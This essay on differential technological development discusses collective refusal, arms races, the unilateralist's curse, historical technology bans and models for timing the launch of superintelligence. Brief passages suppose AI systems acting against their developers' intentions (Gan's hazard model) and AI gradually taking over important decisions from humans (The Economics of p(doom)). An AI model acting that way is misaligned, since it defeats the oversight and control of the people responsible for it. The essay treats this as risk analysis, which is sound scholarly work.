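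If other people's conduct is fixed, the scientist may be right. Glover compares taking the job to casting an extra vote for a candidate who is going to win by thousands, which doesn't affect who wins. A popular reply is to ask what would happen if everybody behaved that way, but Glover doesn't think it helps. The proper question would be what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally good scientist would otherwise take it, and in that case the same research would get done.

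However, one person's choice can often affect what others do. Glover notes that a scientist who publicly refuses on moral grounds may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He can also look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have bothered to do. Sometimes each action prompts more of the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these effects spirals. If each refusal prompts an average of 0.5 more, the first leads to a total of two refusals, including itself. With an average of 0.9, the total is ten.

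Glover admits that such effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might influence nobody by refusing, and his family would suffer.

Glover is much less forgiving when many small contributions add up. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so they change their method. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and each bandit now "takes one bean from each plate" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that we should count each contribution as a fraction of the harm rather than as zero, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

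New Statesman (2025) describes a grimmer version, Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can notice the effect of a single press, but together the presses leave them all in agony.

A small share of an enormous harm can be large. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), lecture notes on Glover, includes a student's objection that a person's share may be too small to make an action wrong, as with one driver's share of the air pollution in Los Angeles. But suppose a hundred scientists refuse to work on the dangerous technology and together delay it by a year. In the example with known dates, the risk falls from 18 per cent to 14 per cent, or about 0.04 percentage points per scientist. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, each scientist's share is worth more than three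 million lives on average.

This calculation assumes that each refusal causes some delay. But if 150 qualified people want 100 jobs, the first 50 refusals don't reduce the number of people working on the technology. Kagan (2011) discusses cases of this kind, in which the results are bad if enough people act but no individual seems to make any difference. An applicant who doesn't know how many others will refuse can still estimate the expected effect of refusing. If there is a 10 per cent chance that at least 50 others will refuse, her refusal reduces the expected number of researchers by 0.1.

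Some people would refuse to build a dangerous technology, however unlikely their refusal was to delay it. Glover discusses Solzhenitsyn's view that a decent person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can make sure it doesn't come through him. Glover respects people who live like this but distrusts the principle, since other people may suffer as a result. Still, if a person objects to building a weapon herself, the fact that somebody else would build it doesn't answer her objection.

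### How competition selects for adopters

Competition can spread a technology even among people who would rather do without it. Dafoe calls one version of this idea military-economic adaptationism. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) summarises it as the view that military and economic competition exerts a strong selection pressure, so somebody will almost certainly build any technology that gives a large strategic advantage.

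A technology can spread without anybody planning it. The countries that adopt it may become richer or stronger, then conquer or outcompete the others, or frighten them into copying. Suppose half the world's economy adopts a technology that raises growth from 2 per cent a year to 3 per cent. After a century, the adopters produce about 73 per cent of the world's output, even if no other country adopts it. If the technology raises growth to 12 per cent, they reach the same share in about ten years. So countries that hold back fall behind quickly only if the advantage is large, and they may have decades before they suffer much from giving up a modest one.

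Poison gas is an example of competition defeating a ban. According to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Scientists and War*, the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 condemned chemical weapons, despite American and British objections. In April 1915, Germany released chlorine at Ypres, and Britain used gas at Loos five months later.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that competition explains as much as its proponents think. People used glass and steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. When factories first spread, water-powered mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-burning steam engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in cities, where desperate workers were plentiful. The delay in using glass and steam is a problem for the theory. The choice of steam over water is less of a problem, because cheap labour gave the owners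 a competitive advantage. It suggests that competition selects the technology that is most profitable for the adopter, even if another works better.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can also fail without competition if enough actors can act alone. Suppose n actors could each build a dangerous technology, and each independently goes ahead with probability q. The probability that they all hold back is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

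| Chance that each actor proceeds | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 20 actors | 50 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

With 20 actors, the chance that at least one builds the technology stays below 10 per cent only if each is more than 99 per cent likely to hold back.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described a form of this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. In their version, everyone means well but people disagree about whether an action would be good. Suppose a technology would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. A single laboratory would build it 16 per cent of the time. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one builds it is 58 per cent, because the most optimistic one can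 go ahead without the others. If the five agreed to build it only when at least three were in favour, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

These figures hold only if the actors decide independently. Laboratories that read the same warnings or fear the same law will tend to make the same decision, so it is less likely that one of them will build the technology while the others hold back.

Delays can be large even though somebody almost always goes ahead over a long enough period, which makes the curse seem to support determinism. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance per year of building the technology. If five of them drop out, the average wait rises from about 10 years to about 20, although the chance that somebody builds it within 50 years falls only from 99 per cent to 92 per cent. In the earlier model with random dates, halving the danger's rate of arrival like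 this cut the risk of catastrophe from 1/3 to 1/4.

The same formula shows why having many groups at work helps people who want to develop a safeguard. If 20 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of inventing a good vaccine, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and a single success may be enough if the inventors share it. Preventing a dangerous technology, by contrast, requires stopping every group that might build it.

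This advantage applies more to inventing a safeguard than to using it. When one unprotected hospital endangers the rest, every hospital has to install the protective system. If 20 hospitals each have an independent 95 per cent chance of installing it, the chance that all of them do is only 36 per cent.

### What happened when people tried

Most attempts at restraint have been laws, treaties and funding rules. Sandberg reviews many of them, and the results vary a great deal.

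In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption because it worried about crime and national security. It largely failed, because people could easily copy the algorithms and code, and because online commerce was growing. The government relaxed most of its export controls in 2000, after about a decade of argument.

Restrictions on embryonic stem cell research are closer to the case of Bostrom's policymaker, who wants to cut funding for a field. In 1996, Congress banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Two years later, researchers in Wisconsin used private money to isolate human embryonic stem cells. A new policy in 2001 allowed federal funding for work on 61 existing cell lines, and several states paid for research themselves to keep it from moving abroad. The restrictions probably slowed the field, but it is hard to say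 by how much, because other funders filled part of the gap, as the futility objection predicts.

Bans on some other technologies have held for decades. Countries agreed to a protocol against blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995, and it came into force on 30 July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first ban on a militarily interesting weapon before its use in battle since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. The Committee overlooked the Hague ban on poison gas, which also preceded the weapon's use in battle but didn't last. The laser protocol has done much better. Sandberg reports that countries have largely supported it and that interest in such weapons appears low, though some have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get round the ban.

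During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to try to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Cremer and Kemp say the convention seems to have curtailed further research, and cite it as evidence that countries can agree to hold back a technology. But Sandberg notes that the technology was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather modification still doesn't exist. The convention may have caused little of the delay, because militaries have less reason to pursue a weapon that doesn't work.

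Human reproductive cloning has a similar history. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and most countries went on to ban cloning people. Almost 30 years later, no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because very few people want the technology.

Biological weapons are the most troubling case. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the convention banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly continued its weapons programme. In *Biohazard*, his memoir of working in the programme, Alibek says his country stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Unlike the ban on chemical weapons, the convention has no enforcement body, but Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has helped limit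 their spread so far.

| Technology | Restraint | Result | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | US export controls, 1990s | Spread anyway | High |
| Embryonic stem cells | US federal funding ban, 1996 | Continued with private and state money | High |
| Biological weapons | International convention, 1972 | Huge secret Soviet stockpile, but limited spread | High in some governments |
| Blinding lasers | International protocol, 1995 | Largely respected for about 31 years | Low |
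| Weather as a weapon | International convention, 1976–77 | No useful weapon after nearly 50 years | Low, as it was unreliable |
| Human cloning | National bans after 1997 | No confirmed births in almost 30 years | Very low |

To work out how long a ban has delayed a technology, we would need to know when people would have developed it without the ban, not just how long the ban has lasted. For most of these cases, nobody knows when that would have been.

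### When restraint works

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or when its use is obvious. They can also work when few people want the technology, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

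Nuclear weapons show how much visible facilities matter. Many governments have wanted them, but more than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have them. Sandberg says keeping the basic science secret proved impossible. Controlling materials and key components was feasible because making a bomb requires difficult engineering. Even so, he thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law.

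A single point of control can help even when demand is high. In 2006 the United States barred banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Determined gamblers could get around the ban, but Sandberg says it prevented a large online gambling market aimed at Americans from growing. The government only had to control the payment companies, which were far fewer than the gamblers.

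He also finds that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the technology itself. Scientists usually work openly and need grants, and companies avoid lawsuits, whereas drug smugglers are already breaking the law. Decades of drug prohibition have drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while production and use remain widespread. A badly designed ban could similarly hold back the people who would have found a defence. Secrecy can also have lasting effects. Since 1952, US law has formally allowed the government to keep patents secret when publication would harm national security, and Sandberg reports that these secrecy orders reduced later inventions even after the government lifted them.

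All the bans he reviews had gaps. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to influence before people understand its effects. By the time those effects are clear, companies and customers may depend on the technology.

### Are bans dismissed too quickly?

Cremer and Kemp accuse scholars who study existential risk of assuming technological determinism without defending it. They argue that influential texts in the field treat dangerous technologies as if they arrive on their own, and describe stopping them as very difficult, undesirable or impossible. Some scholars cite determinism, others cite competition, and others say only that restraint would be a poor use of money. Cremer and Kemp argue that the practical result is the same, because nobody seriously considers giving up a technology.

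They also suspect that some scholars find it convenient to believe technology can't be stopped. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanently failing to reach technological maturity. Someone who accepts that definition has a reason to dislike far-reaching bans even if they would work, so it is hard to tell whether such scholars think technology can't be stopped or don't want it to be.

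Their most direct challenge to differential technological development is that its supporters haven't explained why it is easier than a ban. Speeding up some technologies and slowing others worldwide, when the technologies depend on one another, sounds harder to them than prohibiting the dangerous ones.

Slowing risky technologies does face the same difficulties as a ban, and may need just as much international agreement. Speeding up safer ones doesn't, because one foundation can pay for vaccine research without anyone's permission, while a worldwide ban requires the cooperation of every country able to break it. Cremer and Kemp also ask how anybody can know years in advance which technologies will be risky. That is a serious problem, but it applies to early bans too, since a government has to know what to prohibit.

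In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to Bostrom's remark that giving up technology in general "looks exceedingly unpromising". He argues that repairing a car would also look hopeless if we considered all its thousands of parts at once, but a good mechanic knows which ones are likely to fail. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that governments could hold back a few dangerous branches. Nobody has such a map, but his reply does show that an argument against stopping technology in general doesn't rule out stopping a particular one.

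In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. For example, he thinks opponents of nuclear power plausibly stopped or greatly delayed some types of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, even though they didn't stop nuclear power altogether. If so, a technology's profitability can depend partly on public opposition.

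Nielsen also mentions ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the US government pressed it to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. He believes others could eventually copy the machines, but that it might take well over a decade. ASML is the kind of single control point that Sandberg's conditions favour.

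How useful a partial ban is depends on how the harm grows. Bostrom accepted in 2002 that imperfect regulation might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If a ban eliminates 80 per cent of emissions, it prevents most of the damage. He was more worried about tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single release could be fatal. Glover's two kinds of case differ in the same way, since every stolen bean adds to the hunger but a vote changes an election only if it is the deciding one. Even for the self-copying machines, a ban that delays the release by ten years gives people that time to prepare a defence.

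Another charge against determinists is that their belief is self-fulfilling. This is a fair charge when people would hold back if they trusted one another. The five well-meaning governments in the example all build the technology if they are 90 per cent sure that somebody else will, so a confident prediction of inevitability could push them over that threshold and make itself true. The charge is weak when people simply want the technology. A prediction would affect the selfish governments much less, because they build in any case.

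### Did anyone want the banned technologies?

Determinists can reply that the successful bans mostly concern things few people wanted, and a good deal of evidence supports them. There was little demand for cloned babies or blinding lasers, and weather weapons didn't work. None of the three offered the quick, overwhelming advantages that Barnett and colleagues say people can't resist.

Biological weapons fit the reply less well. In PBS's *Plague War*, the biologist Matthew Meselson says that, according to published accounts, the American tests were very successful. The weapons could cover large areas and were cheap compared with nuclear weapons. So the United States gave up a weapon it had good reason to think would work. A determinist can answer that the country already had nuclear weapons, and that a superpower has little to gain from a cheap weapon poorer countries could copy. The Soviet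 programme also shows that a rival may keep a weapon another country gives up.

Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample because the demand for them is beyond doubt. Non-proliferation has helped keep them from most governments for decades, though it hasn't prevented their existence, and a mild determinist can accept this.

A long delay is unlikely for a weapon that a small team could make in an ordinary laboratory. Sandberg expects that somebody will develop deadly technologies of this kind sooner or later, regardless of attempts to ban them. If he is right, a ban on one of them can only delay it, and the value of the delay depends largely on whether anybody uses the time to develop a defence.

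## Which danger is it better to meet first?

The most powerful defence against a dangerous technology may also be dangerous. Bostrom's main example is superintelligence, an artificial intelligence much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It might destroy humanity or protect humanity from every later weapon. Someone who believes that both superintelligence and these weapons are coming still has to ask which would be better to face first.

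### State risk and step risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Accidental nuclear war is an example, because each year that countries keep missiles ready to launch adds another chance that a warning system will fail, as one did on Petrov's shift. People incur a step risk once, when they pass through a transition. Switching on the first superintelligence would carry a step risk, and so would a large project to cool the planet. Bostrom introduced both terms in *Superintelligence*. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, calls step risk "transition risk".

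Speed affects the two kinds of risk differently. Suppose a state risk is 0.5 per cent a year. If the state lasts a century, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent, but if it ends after 50 years, the chance is 22 per cent. A step risk of 20 per cent stays the same whether people reach the step in 50 years or 100, unless they use the extra time to make it safer.

One technology can carry both state and step hazards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both in a model of AI development. In the model, there is a state hazard for every month that an AI system is in use, since it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. There is also a step hazard for every advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause in development stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the systems already in use remain dangerous.

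### Superintelligence or nanotechnology?

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which might produce self-copying machines. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could advise governments and speed up work on defences against the machines, which would shorten the period of vulnerability. Getting nanotechnology first, he wrote, "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence" (quoted in *Differential technological development*).

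Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 per cent step risk and nanotechnology a 10 per cent one. If superintelligence comes first and completely removes the risk from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. So speeding up the more dangerous of two technologies can lower the total risk.

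The comparison assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that if the risk declines over time, a later arrival might be better. In the example, people have an 80 per cent chance of survival if they meet superintelligence first. If they meet nanotechnology first, they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving it, so their overall chance is better than 80 per cent if preparation cuts the risk from superintelligence below about 11 per cent (1 − 0.8/0.9).

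That means cutting the risk nearly in half. Whether this is realistic depends on how many extra years people get and how quickly AI safety research progresses, and the order of arrival doesn't determine either. Nanotechnology could also change the risk more directly. Bostrom noted that it would make copying a human mind into a computer much easier, and some people might consider this a safer route to superintelligence than building an artificial mind.

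Nielsen questions the other half of the argument, that superintelligence would shorten the period of vulnerability. He says this is "not obvious at all", because superintelligence might help people who build self-copying machines more than people who build defences against them. In the calculation, the nanotechnology risk that remains after superintelligence arrives is close to zero on Bostrom's argument, but if Nielsen is right, it could be higher than the original 10 per cent.

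| Order | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from nanotechnology | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first, removes the later risk | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Superintelligence first, halves the later risk | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Superintelligence first, doesn't change the later risk | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Superintelligence first, doubles the later risk | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Nanotechnology first, no preparation | 20% | 10% | 28% |
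| Nanotechnology first, some preparation | 15% | 10% | 23.5% |
| Nanotechnology first, good preparation | 10% | 10% | 19% |

If neither technology affects the risk from the other, the order doesn't matter. If superintelligence halves the later risk, nanotechnology should come first only if preparation cuts the step risk to about 16 per cent, rather than 11. If superintelligence doesn't reduce the later risk at all, any reduction in the step risk from preparation is enough to make nanotechnology first the better order.

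A superintelligence that its owners fully controlled and used to police the world could probably prevent nanotechnology attacks, while one that anybody could hire might make them easier. So the figure depends on who has the superintelligence as well as what it can do. Nielsen doubts that many people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He wonders whether such judgements follow whichever danger people are discussing, since more people worried about nanotechnology in 2002. Even so, he has come to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies will be essential.

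### How long is it worth waiting?

Nanotechnology isn't the only other danger, and people can choose many possible dates for superintelligence. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, therefore combines all the other threats to humanity's survival into one background state risk, μ. Let p(t) be the step risk of launching superintelligence after t years. If the launch fails, humanity is lost, and if it succeeds, the background risk ends. Humanity's chance of survival is then

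e^(−μt)(1 − p(t)).

The first factor is the chance of reaching the launch date, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor and, if safety research is making progress, raises the second. Differentiating the expression shows that survival improves with time only while p is falling faster than

μ(1 − p).

Suppose the step risk is 20 per cent and the background risk is 0.5 per cent a year. Waiting a year then reduces the total risk only if research cuts the step risk by more than 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.4 percentage points, in that year. If research cuts it from 20 to 19 per cent, people should wait. If research only cuts it to 19.8 per cent, waiting adds more risk than it removes.

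A slow year isn't always a reason to launch, because the rule covers only the immediate future. Suppose researchers make no progress for five years and then cut the step risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The rule favours launching in any of those five years, but waiting for the breakthrough raises the chance of survival from 80 to 88 per cent.

Binder also works out when to stop waiting if the step risk falls by a constant proportion r each year. The fall in p is then rp, and setting it equal to μ(1 − p) gives a best launch risk of

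p = μ/(μ + r).

If r is 10 per cent and the background risk μ is 0.5 per cent a year, people should launch when the step risk falls to 4.8 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes about 14 years. The total risk, including the risk during the wait, is then about 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for launching immediately. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which is Binder's own example, people should wait until the step risk falls to about 1 per cent, which takes about 30 years.

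A background risk that never falls towards zero will eventually destroy humanity. In the model, launching the superintelligence at some point, however dangerous it is, is therefore always better than never launching it. If other inventions made the world safe, this reason to launch would disappear.

Nielsen's objection also affects this rule. Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence ends the background risk. If it instead leaves a risk of ν a year, waiting improves the chance of surviving until a fixed date long after the launch whenever p falls faster than (μ − ν)(1 − p). The threshold therefore depends on how much superintelligence reduces the yearly risk. If it reduces the risk from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent, the threshold in the first example drops from 0.4 to 0.16 percentage points a year. If it helps attackers so much that the risk rises to 0.7 per cent, waiting helps even if the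 step risk isn't falling.

Governments may not want to wait as long as humanity should. A country that fears a nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 2 per cent a year. By the same formula, it would accept a step risk of 17 per cent, although 4.8 per cent is the right figure for humanity. Binder worries that spreading a safety technique could backfire by making superintelligence just safe enough for a frightened government to launch.

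This danger arises only in some cases. Suppose the technique cuts the step risk from 25 to 15 per cent and the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited about four years for ordinary research to bring the risk down to 17 per cent, then launched. The technique makes things worse only if something would have stopped the launch during those four years, such as a treaty that ended the threat of war.

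How fast p falls is the hardest number to estimate. In Gan's scenario, the final AI system is about 57 times as hazardous as a proposed safety limit allows. A laboratory that uses all its computing power for safety research needs at least 17 months to get the system under the limit, and twice as long if that research is half as productive. Gan takes the scenario from other people's judgements because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of research removes. Two people who agree on the rule can therefore still disagree about whether to wait.

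### When the people alive today count most

The rule for delay depends only on whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths don't affect it, since a civilisation can last millions of years even though each of its members dies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the point of view of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

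He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy whenever

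(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years people would have anyway.

The result depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The calculation also treats a tiny chance of an enormously long life as a fair exchange for everything people have now, and few people would accept that exchange. Bostrom recognises this and then considers models in which each extra year is worth less as lives get longer.

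Once the launch date is open, the calculation closely resembles the rule for delay. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the risk afterwards, 1/1,400. If the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Ordinary mortality has taken the place of the background risk to humanity. At 2.5 per cent a year, it is five times the 0.5 per cent in the earlier example, so delay costs far more.

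The table compares the best delays under the two approaches, with a background risk to humanity of 0.5 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in the step risk | Best for existing people's lifespans, starting risk 20% | The same, starting risk 50% | Best for humanity's survival, starting risk 20% | The same, starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 41 years |
| 5% | No delay | 8.7 years | 16 years | 34 years |
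| 10% | 0.3 years | 9.5 years | 14 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 6 years | 7.8 years |

If the step risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who cares only about existing people's lifespans should wait less than four months, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait 14 years. The two agree on the facts, so more evidence about AI wouldn't settle their disagreement.

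The table also shows that the longest delays for existing people come from middling rates of safety progress, a pattern Bostrom emphasises. If progress is very slow, waiting gains too little, and if it is very fast, people don't have to wait long.

Other assumptions also change the answer for existing people, though less dramatically. If they discount future years by 3 per cent a year, the four-month delay becomes about two years and five months, because the distant years they hope to gain are worth less to them. They should also wait longer if they are averse to gambling with their lives. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should launch sooner. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old and the sick usually favours an earlier date too, because they have most to lose from a delay.

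Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a constant rate. Before the relevant system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and develop methods they hope will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress then for several weeks or months, followed by fast progress for about a year and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly, then pause, typically for months or a few years, before using it widely.

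If Bostrom is right about the burst of progress, a long pause is worth more after the system exists than before. But nobody has seen such a burst, and moving quickly at the start is a mistake if competition later makes the pause impossible. Bostrom says that a pause after the system is built but before it is launched depends on deliberate choices by company leaders or governments. A funder who thinks they will choose badly has less reason to hurry towards that choice.

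The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says he wouldn't defend the interests of existing people as the only correct standard, but that they may be part of a more plausible view. He also warns at the start of the online version that he set aside the analysis of humanity's long-run survival and might never complete it.

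The missing analysis could easily reverse the recommendation. In the same paper, Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk and future generations count. Someone who gives future generations some weight will probably want a delay between the two extremes in the table, and the more weight they give, the longer it will be.

### Does faster progress reduce the total risk?

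So far we have treated the background risk as fixed, but it changes as technology advances. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examine how faster progress across all technology affects total risk. They argue that people who want humanity to survive usually have reason to speed progress up.

Their simplest model contains only state risk. Each level of technology has its own yearly hazard, and every society passes through the same levels in the same order. A level's contribution to the cumulative hazard is its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there, so doubling the speed of progress halves that contribution.

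There are then only two possibilities. If advanced technology never makes the world safe, a catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast we move. If it does eventually make the world safe, moving faster improves our chance of surviving until then. Stopping is the worst choice, because the world would stay as dangerous as it is now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the conditions of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

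This is a good argument against expecting stagnation to make us safe, but it gives no reason to think the world will ever become safe. The second model does, on the assumption that as people get richer, they care less about an extra holiday or a larger car and more about staying alive. They therefore become willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety.

In the model, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest goes to safety, either directly or because people give up a profitable but risky technology. The yearly hazard is proportional to

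A^α × x^β,

where α is positive and β is greater than both α and 1. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, as in their simulation. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard doubles. But if they keep their old standard of living and spend the gain on safety, x halves and the hazard falls by half.

A single planner chooses x to balance consumption against survival. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard grows with technology. After a certain point, the planner spends more and more, and the hazard falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution that rises while a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up.

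In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent that value as C^(−γ), where C is consumption, and survival requires γ to be greater than 1. Their simulation sets γ to 1.5, so an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

The simulation starts in 1949 and puts the present hazard at 0.1 per cent a year. In the simulation, the hazard peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting a 20 per cent step risk to 19 per cent would raise it slightly more. Ten years of worldwide progress is far beyond what any funder can buy, but a small reduction in one step risk might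 not be.

An extra 0.7 percentage points is still valuable if the future is long. But faster progress doesn't help when an invention ends human history, a case Ord considers in his essay on advancing progress. Such an invention carries a step risk, which people can't avoid by reaching it sooner. A jump forward does reduce a state risk, because it skips some of the years in which the catastrophe could have happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit both Ord and Bostrom with noticing this informally.

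Their model also allows for risk that comes from developing technologies rather than having them. If each experiment carries the same risk regardless of how many others are running, doing them faster doesn't change the total risk. If simultaneous experiments are more dangerous, going faster raises it. For example, if the yearly hazard from development grows with the square of the speed of progress, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years needed, so the total hazard doubles.

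When both kinds of risk are present, progress can be too fast or too slow. Let g be the speed of progress relative to today's, and suppose state risks contribute a/g to the cumulative hazard and step risks contribute bg. The total hazard is lowest when g = √(a/b).

| State hazard at today's speed (a) | Step hazard at today's speed (b) | Best speed | Total risk at today's speed | Total risk at the best speed |
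|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 times today's | 33% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 times today's | 33% | 29% |

The best speed is never zero if there is any state risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in the newer version of their paper (excerpted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). They write in their 2025 abstract that the safest rate of growth "may easily be high". It may also be lower than the present rate. Permanent stagnation is therefore ruled out as a way to be safe, but someone who thinks AI is mostly a step risk can accept this result and still want to slow AI down.

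Critics have mostly attacked the idea that wealth will make the world safe. The philosopher David Thorstad finds the Kuznets curve an unconvincing reason to expect risk to fall, according to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*. He was criticising an earlier version of the model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current one survives the criticism. The earlier version was less optimistic in one respect, as Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2020 abstract that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields rapidly diminishing returns.

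Assuming a single planner is a bigger problem, because real governments and companies compete, and each bears only part of the harm it may cause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the Kuznets curve depends on people being able to coordinate, and describes it as a result for an economy that humans still control. If AI systems gradually took over the important decisions, a richer humanity might want more safety and be unable to get it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise risk when policy fails badly enough. The two sides disagree about whether rivalry between AI developers is such a failure.

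Their argument also applies only when everything speeds up together. They give an example in which technology speeds up but protections don't. Suppose the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is years from now, while laws and other protections improve on their own schedule and divide the danger by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If faster research raises k to 1.5 and the protections don't speed up, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain.

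AI might be a case of this kind. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the model, raised AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. If so, general economic growth speeds up unsafe AI more than safe AI, and slower growth would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

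## Can anyone tell in advance which research makes the world safer?

Most people would agree that a vaccine is protective and that a tool for engineering pathogens is dangerous. The effects of a new brain implant, or of a theory of how surfaces reflect radar, are much harder to predict. This is a problem for steering research even if technological determinism is completely false, because funders who can change which technologies come first can also change the order for the worse.

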